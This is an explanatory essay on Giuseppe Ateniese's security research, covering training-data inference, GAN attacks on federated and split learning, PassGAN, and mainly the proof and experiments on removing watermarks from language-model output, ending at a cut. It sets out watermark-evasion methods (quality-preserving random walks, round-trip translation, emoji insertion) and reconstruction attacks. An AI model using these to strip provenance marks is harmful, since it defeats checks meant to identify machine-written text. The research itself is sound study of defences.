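# Giuseppe Ateniese on the limits of AI watermarking and the security of language models

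## From cryptography to attacks on machine learning

Giuseppe Ateniese is a cryptographer and professor of computer science at George Mason University in Virginia. Since about 2011 he has also worked, almost always with co-authors, on the security of machine learning, particularly what an attacker can extract from a model or from the people who train it. He co-wrote a 2023 proof that, under stated assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark, meaning a hidden statistical signal that marks a model's output as machine-made. He also co-wrote LLMmap, which identifies the language model behind an application, and Mantis, which uses planted instructions against AI hacking agents.

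According to his own page, *Giuseppe Ateniese*, he earned a first degree from Salerno in 1995 and a doctorate from Genoa in 2000. He taught at Johns Hopkins, where he helped found the Information Security Institute, and at Sapienza in Rome. In January 2016 he joined Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, where he chaired the computer science department, and he moved to George Mason in 2021. Much of his cryptography research concerns data on other people's machines. Provable data possession (2007) lets a client check that a server still holds a file without downloading it. Proxy re-encryption, which he and his co-authors improved in 2005, lets a go-between convert an encrypted message so that a different recipient can decrypt it, without the go-between being able to read it.

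Ateniese has raised concerns about AI's effect on privacy and the speed of its adoption. The bibliography *Giuseppe Ateniese* lists his 2020 talk "Is AI Taking Over the World? No, but It's Making it Less Private" at a workshop on blockchain and cloud security. According to George Mason University's *Mason welcomes new Eminent Scholar in Cybersecurity*, he said when he arrived there that society was embracing AI "in a way that is probably too fast" and that his goal was a safe and private AI framework.

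### What the attacker can reach

Before cryptographers call a system secure, they define an adversary model, a description of what an attacker can see, query and compute. The security claim applies only to that attacker. For example, an encryption scheme may be secure against someone who can obtain encryptions of messages he chooses, but not against someone who can also tamper with the traffic.

What an attacker can do to a machine learning model depends largely on his access to it. With black-box access, he can only send inputs and read outputs, as any chatbot customer can. With white-box access, he can also see the model's parameters. An attack that needs only black-box access is more worrying because far more people can try it. The watermarking proof and LLMmap both assume black-box access. Most of the earlier attacks assume that the attacker has a copy of the model, takes part in training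 it with others, or controls the server that runs the training.

### Properties of a training set

In the first of them, *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) asked whether a company that buys a rival's software can find out what its training data was like. Suppose one company's speech recognition software outperforms its rivals' software, although all of them use the same published algorithms. The advantage presumably lies in the training data, which the company keeps secret.

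The team assumed an attacker who knows which algorithm the vendor used and has a complete copy of the trained classifier, but had no influence on its training. They defended this generous assumption by noting that vendors ship classifiers inside products, which buyers can take apart. That was fair in 2013, but it doesn't describe a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to its outputs.

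The attacker picks a yes-or-no property, such as "all the speakers had Indian accents", and assembles many data sets, roughly half of them with the property. He trains a classifier on each, using the vendor's algorithm. He then writes out the internals of every classifier as rows of numbers, labels each row by whether the property held, and trains one more classifier, the meta-classifier, on those rows. When he feeds it the internals of the vendor's product, it returns a guess about whether the vendor's data had the property. Researchers now call this property inference. The property doesn't have to be something the product uses; the speech software in the experiment had no field for accent.

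For that experiment, Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open collection of speech, to build speech recognisers based on hidden Markov models, which were standard at the time. Each phoneme in a recogniser gave one row of data, with 25 means and 25 variances. On 1,016 test rows, the meta-classifier found 91% of the Indian-accent rows, but a quarter of the rows it labelled Indian were wrong. When the team kept only the five phonemes that differed most between accents, precision for the Indian class rose from 0.75 to 0.95, and the decision tree shrank from more than 811 nodes to 21. A second experiment used 70 classifiers that separate web traffic from DNS traffic (the lookups that turn site names into addresses). The meta-classifier detected whether the web traffic used to train them had gone to Google's search engine, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.93.

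These scores are for individual rows, not whole classifiers. An attacker who pooled all the rows from one product might be more accurate than these scores, or less accurate if the errors cluster. In the traffic experiment, the team cross-validated over rows, so rows from one classifier may have appeared in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the result. The bigger limit, which the team acknowledged, is that they trained the classifiers on strongly biased data, with all one accent or none of it, and such classifiers would be unlikely to reach the market. They argued that attacking a commercial product would only require tuning the attacker's own data sets to subtler properties, but they did not demonstrate this because they had no legal permission to attack a proprietary product.

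The paper also opened an argument about differential privacy that runs through the later work. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $A$ and $B$ that differ in at most one record, and any output $t$,

$$\Pr[M(A)=t] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B)=t].$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, nobody can tell from the output whether a particular record was in the database. Ateniese and colleagues pointed out that this does not hide facts about the database as a whole. They trained a clustering algorithm on the network traffic with and without differential privacy, using 70 training sets for each. In both cases, the cluster centres were in visibly different places depending on whether Google traffic was present. This leak falls outside the adversary model that differential privacy addresses, so it is not a flaw in differential privacy, and the team did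 not present it as one.

### Attacks from inside joint training

Hospitals or phone owners may want a shared model without handing their records to anyone. In collaborative learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on local data and shares only its parameters, or changes to them, through a central server. Google's federated learning is the best-known form. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that an ordinary participant could still produce images resembling another participant's private data.

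The tool is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, say an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real samples $x$ and generated ones, and outputs a probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between the two on the objective

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\ \sum_i \log D(x_i) + \sum_j \log\bigl(1-D(G(z_j))\bigr).$$

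With each update, $D$ gets better at separating real samples from generated ones, and $G$ produces output that $D$ is more likely to classify as real. The generator never receives a real sample. Hitaj and colleagues compared it to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's reactions.

The attack uses the shared model as the discriminator. Suppose the victim holds examples of classes *a* and *b*, and the attacker declares classes *b* and *c*. Everyone trains normally until the model reaches a certain accuracy. On his turn, the attacker downloads the latest parameters and privately trains a generator until the model classifies its output as *a*. He then adds these fakes to his training data under the false label *c*, trains the model on them, and uploads the result as the protocol requires. The victim's copy now has to distinguish real examples of *a* from close imitations, so the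 victim's next update carries finer detail about *a*, which the attacker uses to improve his generator before repeating the cycle.

This attacker has white-box access, as every participant in such a scheme does. The attack worked on handwritten digits even when participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters. The team also tested it on 400 face photographs, with 40 honest participants who each had pictures of one person and a single attacker who had no data. The generator produced a recognisable likeness of the targeted face. Usable images began to appear once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

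The generator produces a typical member of a class rather than recovering a record from the victim's device. A typical handwritten 3 reveals nothing private, but in the face experiment each class was one person, so a typical member was a portrait of that person. Hitaj and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that fake medical records that look like generic medical records may reveal nothing of interest, whereas fake records that all show cancer might reveal something. But they argued that few people would use a system that let strangers produce images indistinguishable in practice from those in their photo folder. This argument is persuasive wherever a class corresponds to a person or a sensitive condition, but it does not support the abstract's much broader statement that distributed learning is "fundamentally broken".

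The dispute over differential privacy is partly about what counts as one record. Hitaj and colleagues attacked a scheme by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov that added noise to protect each training example. This record-level protection hides whether a particular photo of Alice was in the data, and a GAN can draw a new picture of her without violating it. Hitaj and colleagues wrote that user-level protection, which treats everything on a person's device as a single record, would stop their attack, but that nobody yet knew how to build a working system with it.

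Their experiments support a narrower claim than the one they argued for. The attack succeeded with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter. Even a budget of 10 guarantees little, since it lets the probability of an output change by a factor of about 22,000 when one record changes. The team admitted that budgets this large make the effect of differential privacy questionable. At 0.01, both the attack and the training failed. They argued that the attack works whenever the model is learning, whichever record-level scheme is in use. That is plausible, but they did not test it between 0.01 and 10, where any useful systems would lie.

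In split learning, the client runs the first few layers of a neural network on private data and sends the intermediate output to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns gradients, the corrections that tell the client how to adjust its layers. The server never sees the data or the client's layers and cannot query those layers, so by the usual measure it has less than black-box access. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, which appeared at the CCS security conference in 2021, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) noticed that controlling the gradients is more useful to the server than query access would be, because the client adjusts its layers in whatever direction the gradients point.

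Their attack requires no knowledge of the client's architecture or training task, but the malicious server needs a public data set of the same general kind as the client's data, such as other people's faces if the client trains on faces.

1. On the public data, the server trains a small "pilot" network that encodes images, together with an inverse network that decodes them again.
2. It trains a discriminator to tell the pilot's encodings from the outputs the client sends.
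3. Instead of gradients for the agreed task, it returns gradients that push the client's outputs towards whatever the discriminator takes for the pilot's encodings.
4. Once the two kinds of output overlap, the server runs the client's outputs through the inverse network and reads off the private images.

The client has in effect learned to encode its data in a format the server chose. Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed handwritten digits within about 1,000 training rounds and celebrity faces within about 3,000. Using a quite different face collection as the public data made almost no difference. When they removed every example of one digit from the public set, the server could still reconstruct that digit, though slightly less well. The attack also allowed property inference, which Karan Ganju and colleagues had extended to neural networks in 2018. By swapping the inverse network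 for a simple classifier, the malicious server could infer the sex of the person in a private photo with more than 90% accuracy.

One proposed defence penalises the client's network for producing outputs that correlate with its inputs. It blocked the attack only when the penalty was too heavy for the model to learn, and the server could cancel even that penalty by multiplying its own loss by 25.

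A client might also notice that something is wrong and quit. Pasquini and colleagues thought this would be hard, because the client never holds the whole network and a dishonest server can send back fake results that look like progress. However, *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) gave clients a method for detecting such hijacking during training. *SplitOut* (2023) then showed that an off-the-shelf outlier detector, applied to the gradients a client receives, separates hijacking servers from honest ones with almost perfect accuracy, using modest computing power on the client's side. It also detected an attacker designed to evade an earlier defence. The server still controls what the client learns, but a client who checks can stop before the attack converges.

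### PassGAN and the 2023 headlines

The fourth work uses machine learning to attack passwords. Websites normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that can't be directly reversed. An attacker who steals the file has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Tools such as HashCat and John the Ripper do this with dictionaries of leaked passwords and hand-written rules, such as "append 123" or "replace a with 4". In *PassGAN* (2017), Hitaj and Ateniese, with Paolo Gasti and Fernando Perez-Cruz, trained a GAN on leaked passwords so that it would learn such patterns without hand-written rules. The attacker needs only an old leak to train on and a stolen file of hashes, not access to anyone's model.

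The team trained on passwords of up to ten characters from the 2009 leak of the site RockYou, and tested on 1,978,367 others from the same leak that did not occur in the training data. In the revised version of the paper, the comparison came out like this:

| Guessing method | Distinct guesses | Test passwords matched | Distinct guesses PassGAN needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper, SpiderLab rules | 1 billion | 23.3% | 1.4 billion |
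| Markov model (3-gram) | 490 million | 26.9% | 2.47 billion |
| HashCat, gen2 rules | 1 billion | 30.2% | 4.8 billion |
| HashCat, Best64 rules | 360 million | 31.8% | 5.06 billion |
| FLA (an earlier neural network) | 740 million | 33.0% | 6 billion |

PassGAN eventually matched more passwords than any rival tool, reaching 34.2% after seven billion distinct guesses. But it needed about 14 times as many guesses as HashCat's Best64 rules to equal their result, somewhat more than the "one order of magnitude" stated in the paper's text. It also repeated many guesses, taking more than 30 billion samples to produce five billion distinct ones. More interestingly, it guessed passwords that Best64 missed, so adding its output to that of Best64 raised matches by 51% on RockYou and by 73% on a leak from LinkedIn.

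Hitaj and Ateniese argued that the number of guesses hardly matters, since an attacker can generate them in advance and store a trillion on a cheap disk. This holds when testing a guess takes almost no time, but many sites use deliberately slow hashes to make each test take longer.

Matt Weir (2017), a researcher on password cracking, told the John the Ripper mailing list that PassGAN's first results "were very poor" and that FLA, an earlier neural network from Carnegie Mellon, was much more effective. He also objected that the team had used an odd rule set for John the Ripper and had combined HashCat with PassGAN but with nothing else. The revised paper kept the rule set, but it fixed a bug that had cut the output of distinct passwords to about a quarter, and it added FLA and two other methods to the comparison. PassGAN needed about eight times as many guesses as FLA, which supports Weir's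 criticism on efficiency.

Publicity took little notice. Stevens Institute of Technology promoted the work as AI that attacks passwords "with remarkable speed and skill", though speed was the one thing PassGAN lacked. Then in the spring of 2023 Home Security Heroes, which TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Instantly Crack Simple Passwords With AI* describes as a home security information and reviews website, ran PassGAN on some 15.6 million common passwords. As ZDNET's *How an AI tool could crack your passwords in seconds* reported, it claimed to have cracked 51% of them in under a minute, 65% within an hour, 71% within a day and 81% within a month. (The 51% has nothing to do with the 51% in the original paper, which was a gain over HashCat.)

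According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the test passwords came from RockYou, the same leak that Hitaj and Ateniese had used for training. Hitaj and Ateniese had deleted from their test set every password the network had already seen, because otherwise the test would partly measure memory. The cracking times are also a poor guide to what AI adds, since any cracking tool can find common short passwords quickly. Ordinary tools check billions of guesses per second against a fast hash, so HashCat would get through all its Best64 guesses, and match nearly a third of the unseen passwords in the 2017 test, in less than a second. Barker (2023), in *AI can crack your passwords (and other very old news)*, agreed that AI can crack passwords but told readers not to worry about it. Barker was writing for 1Password, which sells a password manager, but the table above supports the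 "old news" part.

PassGAN had successors in research. HashCat added an interface that accepts guesses from outside programs like PassGAN. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) credits PassGAN as the first use of GANs for the task and traces a weakness in its training to the generator's final layer, which can leave the network with too little signal to learn from. Language models have since outperformed it. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reports that PassGPT, a 2023 system by Javier Rando and colleagues that uses the GPT-2 architecture, recovered 41.9% of a test set, compared with 23.3% for the best GANs.

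## The proof that strong watermarks can be removed

Ateniese's earlier attacks each worked against one kind of system. In November 2023, he and five co-authors published a result about a whole class of defences in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). They proved that, under assumptions they considered natural, an attacker can remove the watermark from a model's output without making the output worse, even without knowing which watermarking scheme was used. Ateniese's co-authors were Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and Boaz Barak at Harvard, Danilo Francati at George Mason, and Daniele Venturi at Sapienza. The team presented the paper in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

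### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Usually several tokens would fit, so the choice among them can carry a hidden signal.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used that room to favour "green" words. Before each token, the software feeds the preceding text and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to every green token's score. The bonus tips the choice towards green when many words would fit, but changes almost nothing when only one does, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This protects the quality of the text, but it also means very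 predictable text carries hardly any watermark.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who writes $T$ tokens without knowing the key will use about $\gamma T$ green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number, $|s|_G$, exceeds this:

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

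One sample passage had 36 tokens, and a quarter of the vocabulary was green. A human writer would have used about 9 green tokens, but the passage had 28. That puts $z$ above 7, and the probability of getting so many green tokens by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000.

The watermark remains detectable after a fair amount of editing. In a stricter version that bans red tokens outright, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 can turn at most 400 tokens red, because each change also alters the lists for the next token. This still leaves $z$ at 6.3 or higher. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that erasing the watermark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, in *Provable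 Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023), used one fixed green list throughout and proved that this doubles the resistance to edits. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the secret key in their scheme, known as Unigram, is the green list.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Such guarantees cover only an attacker who makes a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They think weak watermarks can still help keep AI text out of training data or make cheating on an assignment more of a nuisance. A strong watermark must resist any attack by someone with limited computing power, unless the attack clearly lowers the quality of the output. The conference version (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) opens with a quotation from a 2023 US executive order that defined watermarks as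 information that is "typically difficult to remove", a phrase that doesn't specify how determined the remover is.

The proof covers public schemes, in which anyone can run the detector, and secret-key schemes, in which only someone with the key can. Secret-key schemes are harder to attack because the attacker can't check whether the watermark is gone. Zhang and colleagues also let the detector see the original prompt and let the watermark's designer alter the model's internals. Since they were trying to prove that strong watermarking is impossible, every advantage they gave the defender made the result stronger.

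The proof depends on the exact definition of the false positive rate. A scheme has a false positive rate of at most $\epsilon_{pos}$ if, for every prompt $x$ and every fixed text $y$,

$$\Pr_k[\mathrm{Detect}_k(x,y)=1] \le \epsilon_{pos},$$

where the probability is over the random choice of the key $k$. The text is fixed and the key is random. So if someone picks a text without using any information about the key, the detector will flag it with probability at most $\epsilon_{pos}$, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The attacker only has to end up with a text that has nothing to do with the key.

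The attacker also has to keep the quality up. Earlier attackers usually tried to paraphrase the watermarked text, keeping its meaning. But a student who wants to pass off a machine-written essay can use any essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured quality by a function $Q(x,y)$, which grades the answer $y$ as a response to the prompt $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the detector doesn't flag the new answer and that answer's grade is at least as high as the original's.

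This gives the attacker more freedom, which the general result requires. If a prompt asks for a story, the model can embed its watermark in the characters' names, and a paraphrase that keeps the names won't remove it. If the prompt specifies the names, the attacker can't change them, but they can't carry a watermark either.

### What the attacker needs

The theorem assumes the attacker has two tools, which cryptographers call oracles because the proof doesn't depend on how they work. The quality oracle computes $Q(x,y)$ for any answer the attacker submits. It only needs to recognise good answers up to the level the watermarked model produces.

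The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an answer, such as replacing a few words or repainting a patch of an image. The change may often make the answer worse, because the theorem requires only that it have some minimum probability, $\epsilon_{pert}$, of not lowering the quality.

The theorem also places a condition on the good answers to a prompt, which are those that meet a chosen pass mark. These answers form a graph, with an arrow from one to another wherever the perturbation oracle could turn the first into the second. The theorem assumes that this graph is irreducible, meaning that the attacker can get from any good answer to any other by a chain of small changes without passing through a bad one. It also assumes that the graph is aperiodic, which rules out a walk that returns to its starting point only at regular intervals.

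On such a graph, a long enough random walk settles into the same stationary distribution wherever it starts. Similarly, after enough shuffles, you can infer almost nothing about a deck's original order from its current one. The mixing time is the number of steps the walk takes to get within a small error $\epsilon_{dist}$ of the stationary distribution.

### The random walk

The attack runs as follows.

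1. The attacker scores the watermarked answer with the quality oracle. Its score, $q_0$, becomes the pass mark.
2. He asks the perturbation oracle for a small random change to the current version.
3. He scores the result. If it reaches $q_0$, he keeps it; if not, he discards it and tries again from the version he had.
4. He repeats this until he has accepted more changes than the mixing time, then outputs the current version.

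This is rejection sampling, in which the attacker proposes random changes and keeps only those that pass. Because he compares each version's score with the original's, many small losses can't add up to a large one.

After enough steps, the current version is close to a random draw from the stationary distribution. That distribution depends on the prompt, the pass mark and the two oracles, none of which involves the watermark key. So the attacker gets a final answer that is almost unrelated to the key without having to locate the watermark, and the detector flags that answer about as often as it would flag unwatermarked text.

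The proof as written has a gap. The pass mark is the score of the watermarked answer, and the model used the key to write that answer. A contrived scheme could let the key decide how good the answer is, then have the detector test for that level of quality. The walk would then depend on the key through the pass mark, and the proof would not cover the scheme. But the scheme's operator would have to give some users worse answers on purpose. An attacker could also get round it by fixing a pass mark in advance, at the risk of ending up with a somewhat worse answer.

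Each proposed change passes with probability at least $\epsilon_{pert}$, so one accepted step takes at most $1/\epsilon_{pert}$ attempts on average. The attacker therefore needs $O(t_{max}/\epsilon_{pert})$ queries to the perturbation oracle, where $t_{max}$ is the longest mixing time over the models and prompts in question.

The attacker then succeeds with probability about $(1-\epsilon_{pos})/2$. He could at best reach $1-\epsilon_{pos}$, since the detector may flag even an unrelated text. The halving comes from a cautious assumption, which requires the graph to be well connected only for pass marks at or above the median quality of watermarked answers. An answer reaches that median about half the time, and the theorem counts the other half as failures.

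In the paper's example, the false positive rate is 1/10 and half of all changes preserve quality. The attacker needs about two attempts per step and succeeds with probability $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{9}{10}=\frac{9}{20}$, or 45%. An extended version of the theorem replaces the median with any percentile $v$, which makes the probability roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{100}\right)(1-\epsilon_{pos}),$$

provided the walk is long enough. At the 5th percentile this is 85.5%, and as $v$ falls towards zero it approaches 9/10. In exchange, the graph has to stay connected at lower pass marks too.

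No school could use a detector that accused one innocent student in ten. At the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested, the attacker's maximum success rate rises from 90% to about 99.997%. It gets closer to 100% as the defender reduces the rate of false accusations.

The theorem doesn't put a number on $t_{max}$, though. A standard bound on the mixing time is

$$O\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{min}\,\epsilon_{dist}}\right),$$

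where $\pi_{min}$ is the stationary probability of the least likely answer and $g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. If the good answers form clusters with few paths between them, $g$ is close to 1 and the walk may take a very long time. Nobody can compute $g$ for essays, since the matrix would need a row for every possible essay. Ateniese, Francati and Venturi later accepted that the theorem doesn't say when removal happens; with two other co-authors, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, they derived a numerical limit for a narrower class of schemes.

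### Why the authors expected the assumptions to hold

Zhang and colleagues based the quality oracle on the idea that checking work is no harder than producing it, which they said they could not formally prove. An attacker could use a weaker open model as the oracle, or ask the watermarked model to grade its own output. *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the paper by Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), added that a watermark needs output that can vary in many ways. A yes-or-no verdict has almost no room to vary, so a watermarked model can also serve as the oracle.

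The perturbation oracle is harder to defend, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it can fail. If the prompt asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a prescribed format, there is only one good answer, so the attacker has no other good answer to move to. But the model can't embed a watermark in that case either, because it has no alternatives to choose from. More generally, a scheme with few false positives requires many good answers, of which the key identifies only a small share as watermarked. They concluded that wherever a watermark is possible, the attacker should have other good answers to move to. They also considered good answers that the model would almost never write, which might be cut off from the rest of the graph. They proposed weighting each answer by its probability under the model, and said that this would leave the argument unchanged.

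This defence establishes that there must be many good answers, but the theorem also requires that small, quality-preserving edits connect them. An essay for a proposition and an essay against it may both deserve an A, while most versions halfway between them would not. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the mixing assumption and the quality oracle on real text and disputed both.

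Zhang and colleagues also argued that progress in AI would help the attacker more than the defender, and offered a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good answers, some of them watermarked. The attacker adds the condition that the answer's hash, a number between 1 and $2^{256}$ computed from its text, must be below $2^{256}/N$. Each good answer meets this condition with probability $1/N$, so on average one does. A model able to satisfy the prompt then has no choice among answers that it could use to hide a watermark. The attacker doesn't know $N$, but he can find it by binary search, and he can try another hash function if the first one doesn't work.

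In November 2023, models could not evaluate even simple hash functions, and the team stressed that this experiment was not their actual attack. A model that can run code can now compute a hash easily, but finding a good essay with the right hash is much harder. With a cryptographic hash, the model would have to try about $N$ drafts, and $N$ is astronomically large for an essay. The experiment still illustrates that a model able to follow more exacting instructions can also be told to give up the freedom a watermark needs.

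### The 2023 experiments

The team tested the attack on text by having Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, continue news articles from their first 20 tokens, usually for 200 tokens. They used T5-XL, an older and weaker model, as the perturbation oracle. It blanked out a short run of words and filled the gap. A reward model trained on human preferences between chatbot answers scored each new version, and GPT-3.5 then checked those that passed for errors and incoherence. If too many new versions failed in a row, the program undid its last step.

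They attacked Unigram, the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and EXP, a scheme by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues that leaves the model's distribution of text unchanged when averaged over keys. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared the texts before and after. A strong preference for the attacked text scored +1, a strong preference for the original scored −1, and anything else scored 0.

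| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.236 | 1.628 | −0.0877 |
| Unigram | 8.210 | 1.456 | −0.0812 |
| EXP | 3.540 | 0.745 | −0.0675 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag 5% of unwatermarked texts. On longer texts of 400 to 800 tokens, the green-list watermark grew stronger with length, but the score after the attack levelled off.

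The quality scores make the attack look somewhat better than it was. They average only the texts that were successfully attacked. The team had also removed watermarked texts that were already poor, such as very repetitive ones. A slight preference counted as zero, so an attack that made every text slightly worse would still have scored a perfect 0.

In the standard setting, the program also had access to the detector, which the theorem's attacker does not have. It ran the detector on each intermediate version and stopped once $z$ fell below 1.645. Zhang and colleagues thought this realistic for a user who roughly knows the detector's threshold. For a user who doesn't, they suggested stopping once about 70% of the words in a 500-word text had changed.

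Stopping early also means that the experiments hardly test the mixing assumption. In one example, an article about the American football player Hakeem Butler, the $z$ score fell from 7.34 to 5.35 after five accepted changes, to 4.59 after ten and to 2.78 after fifteen. The last score is well below the suggested threshold of 4, but the text was still recognisably the same article, in the same order, with details altered. Butler now drove to Indianapolis from Iowa City, for example, whereas before he had taken a bus. The walk had removed enough green words to bring the score below the threshold long before the text could have become independent of the original. This is good evidence against these schemes, but it does little to show that real text satisfies the theorem's conditions.

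If T5 could write good articles unaided, the attacker wouldn't need the watermarked model. The team had T5 write 40 continuations alone, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. The comparison leaves out GPT-3.5, which was more capable than Llama-2-7B and could have written the articles itself. The attacker would still have a reason to use GPT-3.5 only as a judge if its writing carried a watermark. The team admitted that the method was slow. They imagined a student with a week until the deadline paying hundreds of dollars to use GPT-4 as the quality oracle.

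They also tested two image watermarks: Invisible Watermark, the default for the Stable Diffusion family of image generators, and Stable Signature, which trains the mark into the part of the generator that produces the final picture. An older Stable Diffusion model repainted small random squares, and a reward model rejected changes that made the picture worse. After 100 accepted changes, the average p-value, the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance, rose from about 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark and from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature. An automated measure of how well the images matched their prompts fell only slightly, from 35.64 to 35.51 for Invisible Watermark and from 33.91 to 33.40 for Stable Signature. GPT-4's scores were −0.138 and −0.0875, respectively. Zhang and colleagues called the image results preliminary because the repainting model was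 not much weaker than the models they were attacking.

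## Whether the assumptions hold, and what follows for labelling laws

The 2023 experiments stopped long before a text could lose its connection to the original, so they left the theorem's main premise almost untested. In 2025, Harel-Canada and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested it. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, write 270 watermarked texts in response to prompts from education, journalism and creative writing. Each text carried one of three watermarks: the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues; SIR, which bases the green list on the meaning of the preceding words; or Adaptive, which marks only the places where many words would fit. They then attacked the texts with seven kinds of random change, from swapping single words to paraphrasing the whole document.

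### Whether the walk forgets its starting point

Nobody can compute the mixing time for essays, so the team measured it indirectly. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the random walk from one, and regularly asked a language model which one the altered text had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. The walks ran for 100 steps when each step paraphrased a document and for up to 1,000 when each step changed a word.

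In 4,555 such tests, Llama identified the right origin 98.84% of the time. Two stronger models identified the origin in the remaining 53 cases, bringing the total to 100%, so none of these walks had come close to mixing.

The watermark may still have been removed, however. A story can lose the word choices that carry the signal but keep the plot and characters that make it easy to trace. Mixing guarantees removal, but an attacker can also remove the watermark without it.

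Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubted that small edits could turn any good answer into any other while keeping every version in between good. A story like *Star Wars*, for example, could hardly become *The Lord of the Rings* without passing through some muddled mixtures of the two. They suggested that larger edits or brief drops in quality might solve this problem. The theorem allows larger edits but not drops in quality.

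### Whether a machine can judge quality

For the quality oracle, the team collected 795 human judgments comparing altered texts with their originals, then checked how well automated judges agreed with them. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained further on this task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines how often a judge's positive verdicts are right with how many of the true positives it finds. The paper's abstract calls the figure accuracy, which is a different measure.)

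A judge's wrong approvals harm an attack more than its wrong rejections. If the judge wrongly rejects a change, the attacker loses a little time and tries another, but if it wrongly approves one, the text gets worse. An unmodified Llama judge had a much lower overall score, 66.9%, but humans agreed with 84.6% of its approvals. The team ran the main attacks with a cheaper judge, InternLM, which had done better than another local model in a human trial. But humans agreed with only 65.7% of its approvals, so it guided the attacks rather poorly.

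### How often removal succeeded

The team counted a watermark as removed if the final detection score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. For each combination of watermark and attack, volunteers then compared up to 20 successfully attacked texts with the originals. The table gives the attack that did best against each watermark after this review.

| Watermark | Best attack after human review | Watermark removed | Removed with quality kept (estimate) |
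|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Refilling gaps of six tokens | 32% | 23% |
| SIR | Paraphrasing one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive | Paraphrasing the whole document | 45% | 18% |
| Average of all 21 combinations | | 26% | 10% |

The averages understate what a competent attacker could do, since they include word swaps that almost never worked. The human test was also strict, because an attacked text as good as the original still failed whenever a volunteer happened to prefer the original. But even the best attack failed about half the time, and the green-list result used the same kind of edit as the 2023 experiments.

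None of this refutes the theorem, which assumes that the walk mixes and the judge is reliable, but it does mean the theorem applies much less in practice. One of the document paraphrasers took 213 seconds per step, so a walk of 100 steps took nearly six hours and still didn't mix.

The original team had claimed less for their attack than for their proof. In *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, a talk a month after the paper appeared, Barak (2023) called the assumptions natural but open to debate and said the attack as implemented was "not perfect". Edelman and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that was neither perfect nor very efficient. In 2025, Francati and colleagues, Ateniese among them, went further, writing that removing a watermark from text "typically requires extensive edits that inevitably alter content". They didn't discuss the Los Angeles experiments, but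 their remark fits those experiments well.

### Whether better models change the answer

The judges and paraphrasers in those experiments are now old. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might judge quality well enough to make the attack work. Better judges would let an attacker make larger changes without ruining the text, though they wouldn't make the walk mix faster.

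Better models also make the walk less necessary. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a 2026 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed easier ways to remove a text watermark. A user can translate the text into French and back, have an open model paraphrase it, or ask the model to put an emoji between the words and then delete the emojis. Aaronson proposed one of the first watermarks for language models while at OpenAI in 2022, so he had no reason to exaggerate the weakness. A commenter, Anupam, reported that a study had confirmed the weakness experimentally.

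These shortcuts are less general than the theorem. Some newer watermarks mark the meaning of a passage rather than its words, and Aaronson expects them to be much harder to remove, though they have no theoretical guarantees. But as open models improve, more people can use an unmarked model to paraphrase a text or to write it. I think this is a bigger threat to text watermarks than the random walk.

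### The case for weak watermarks

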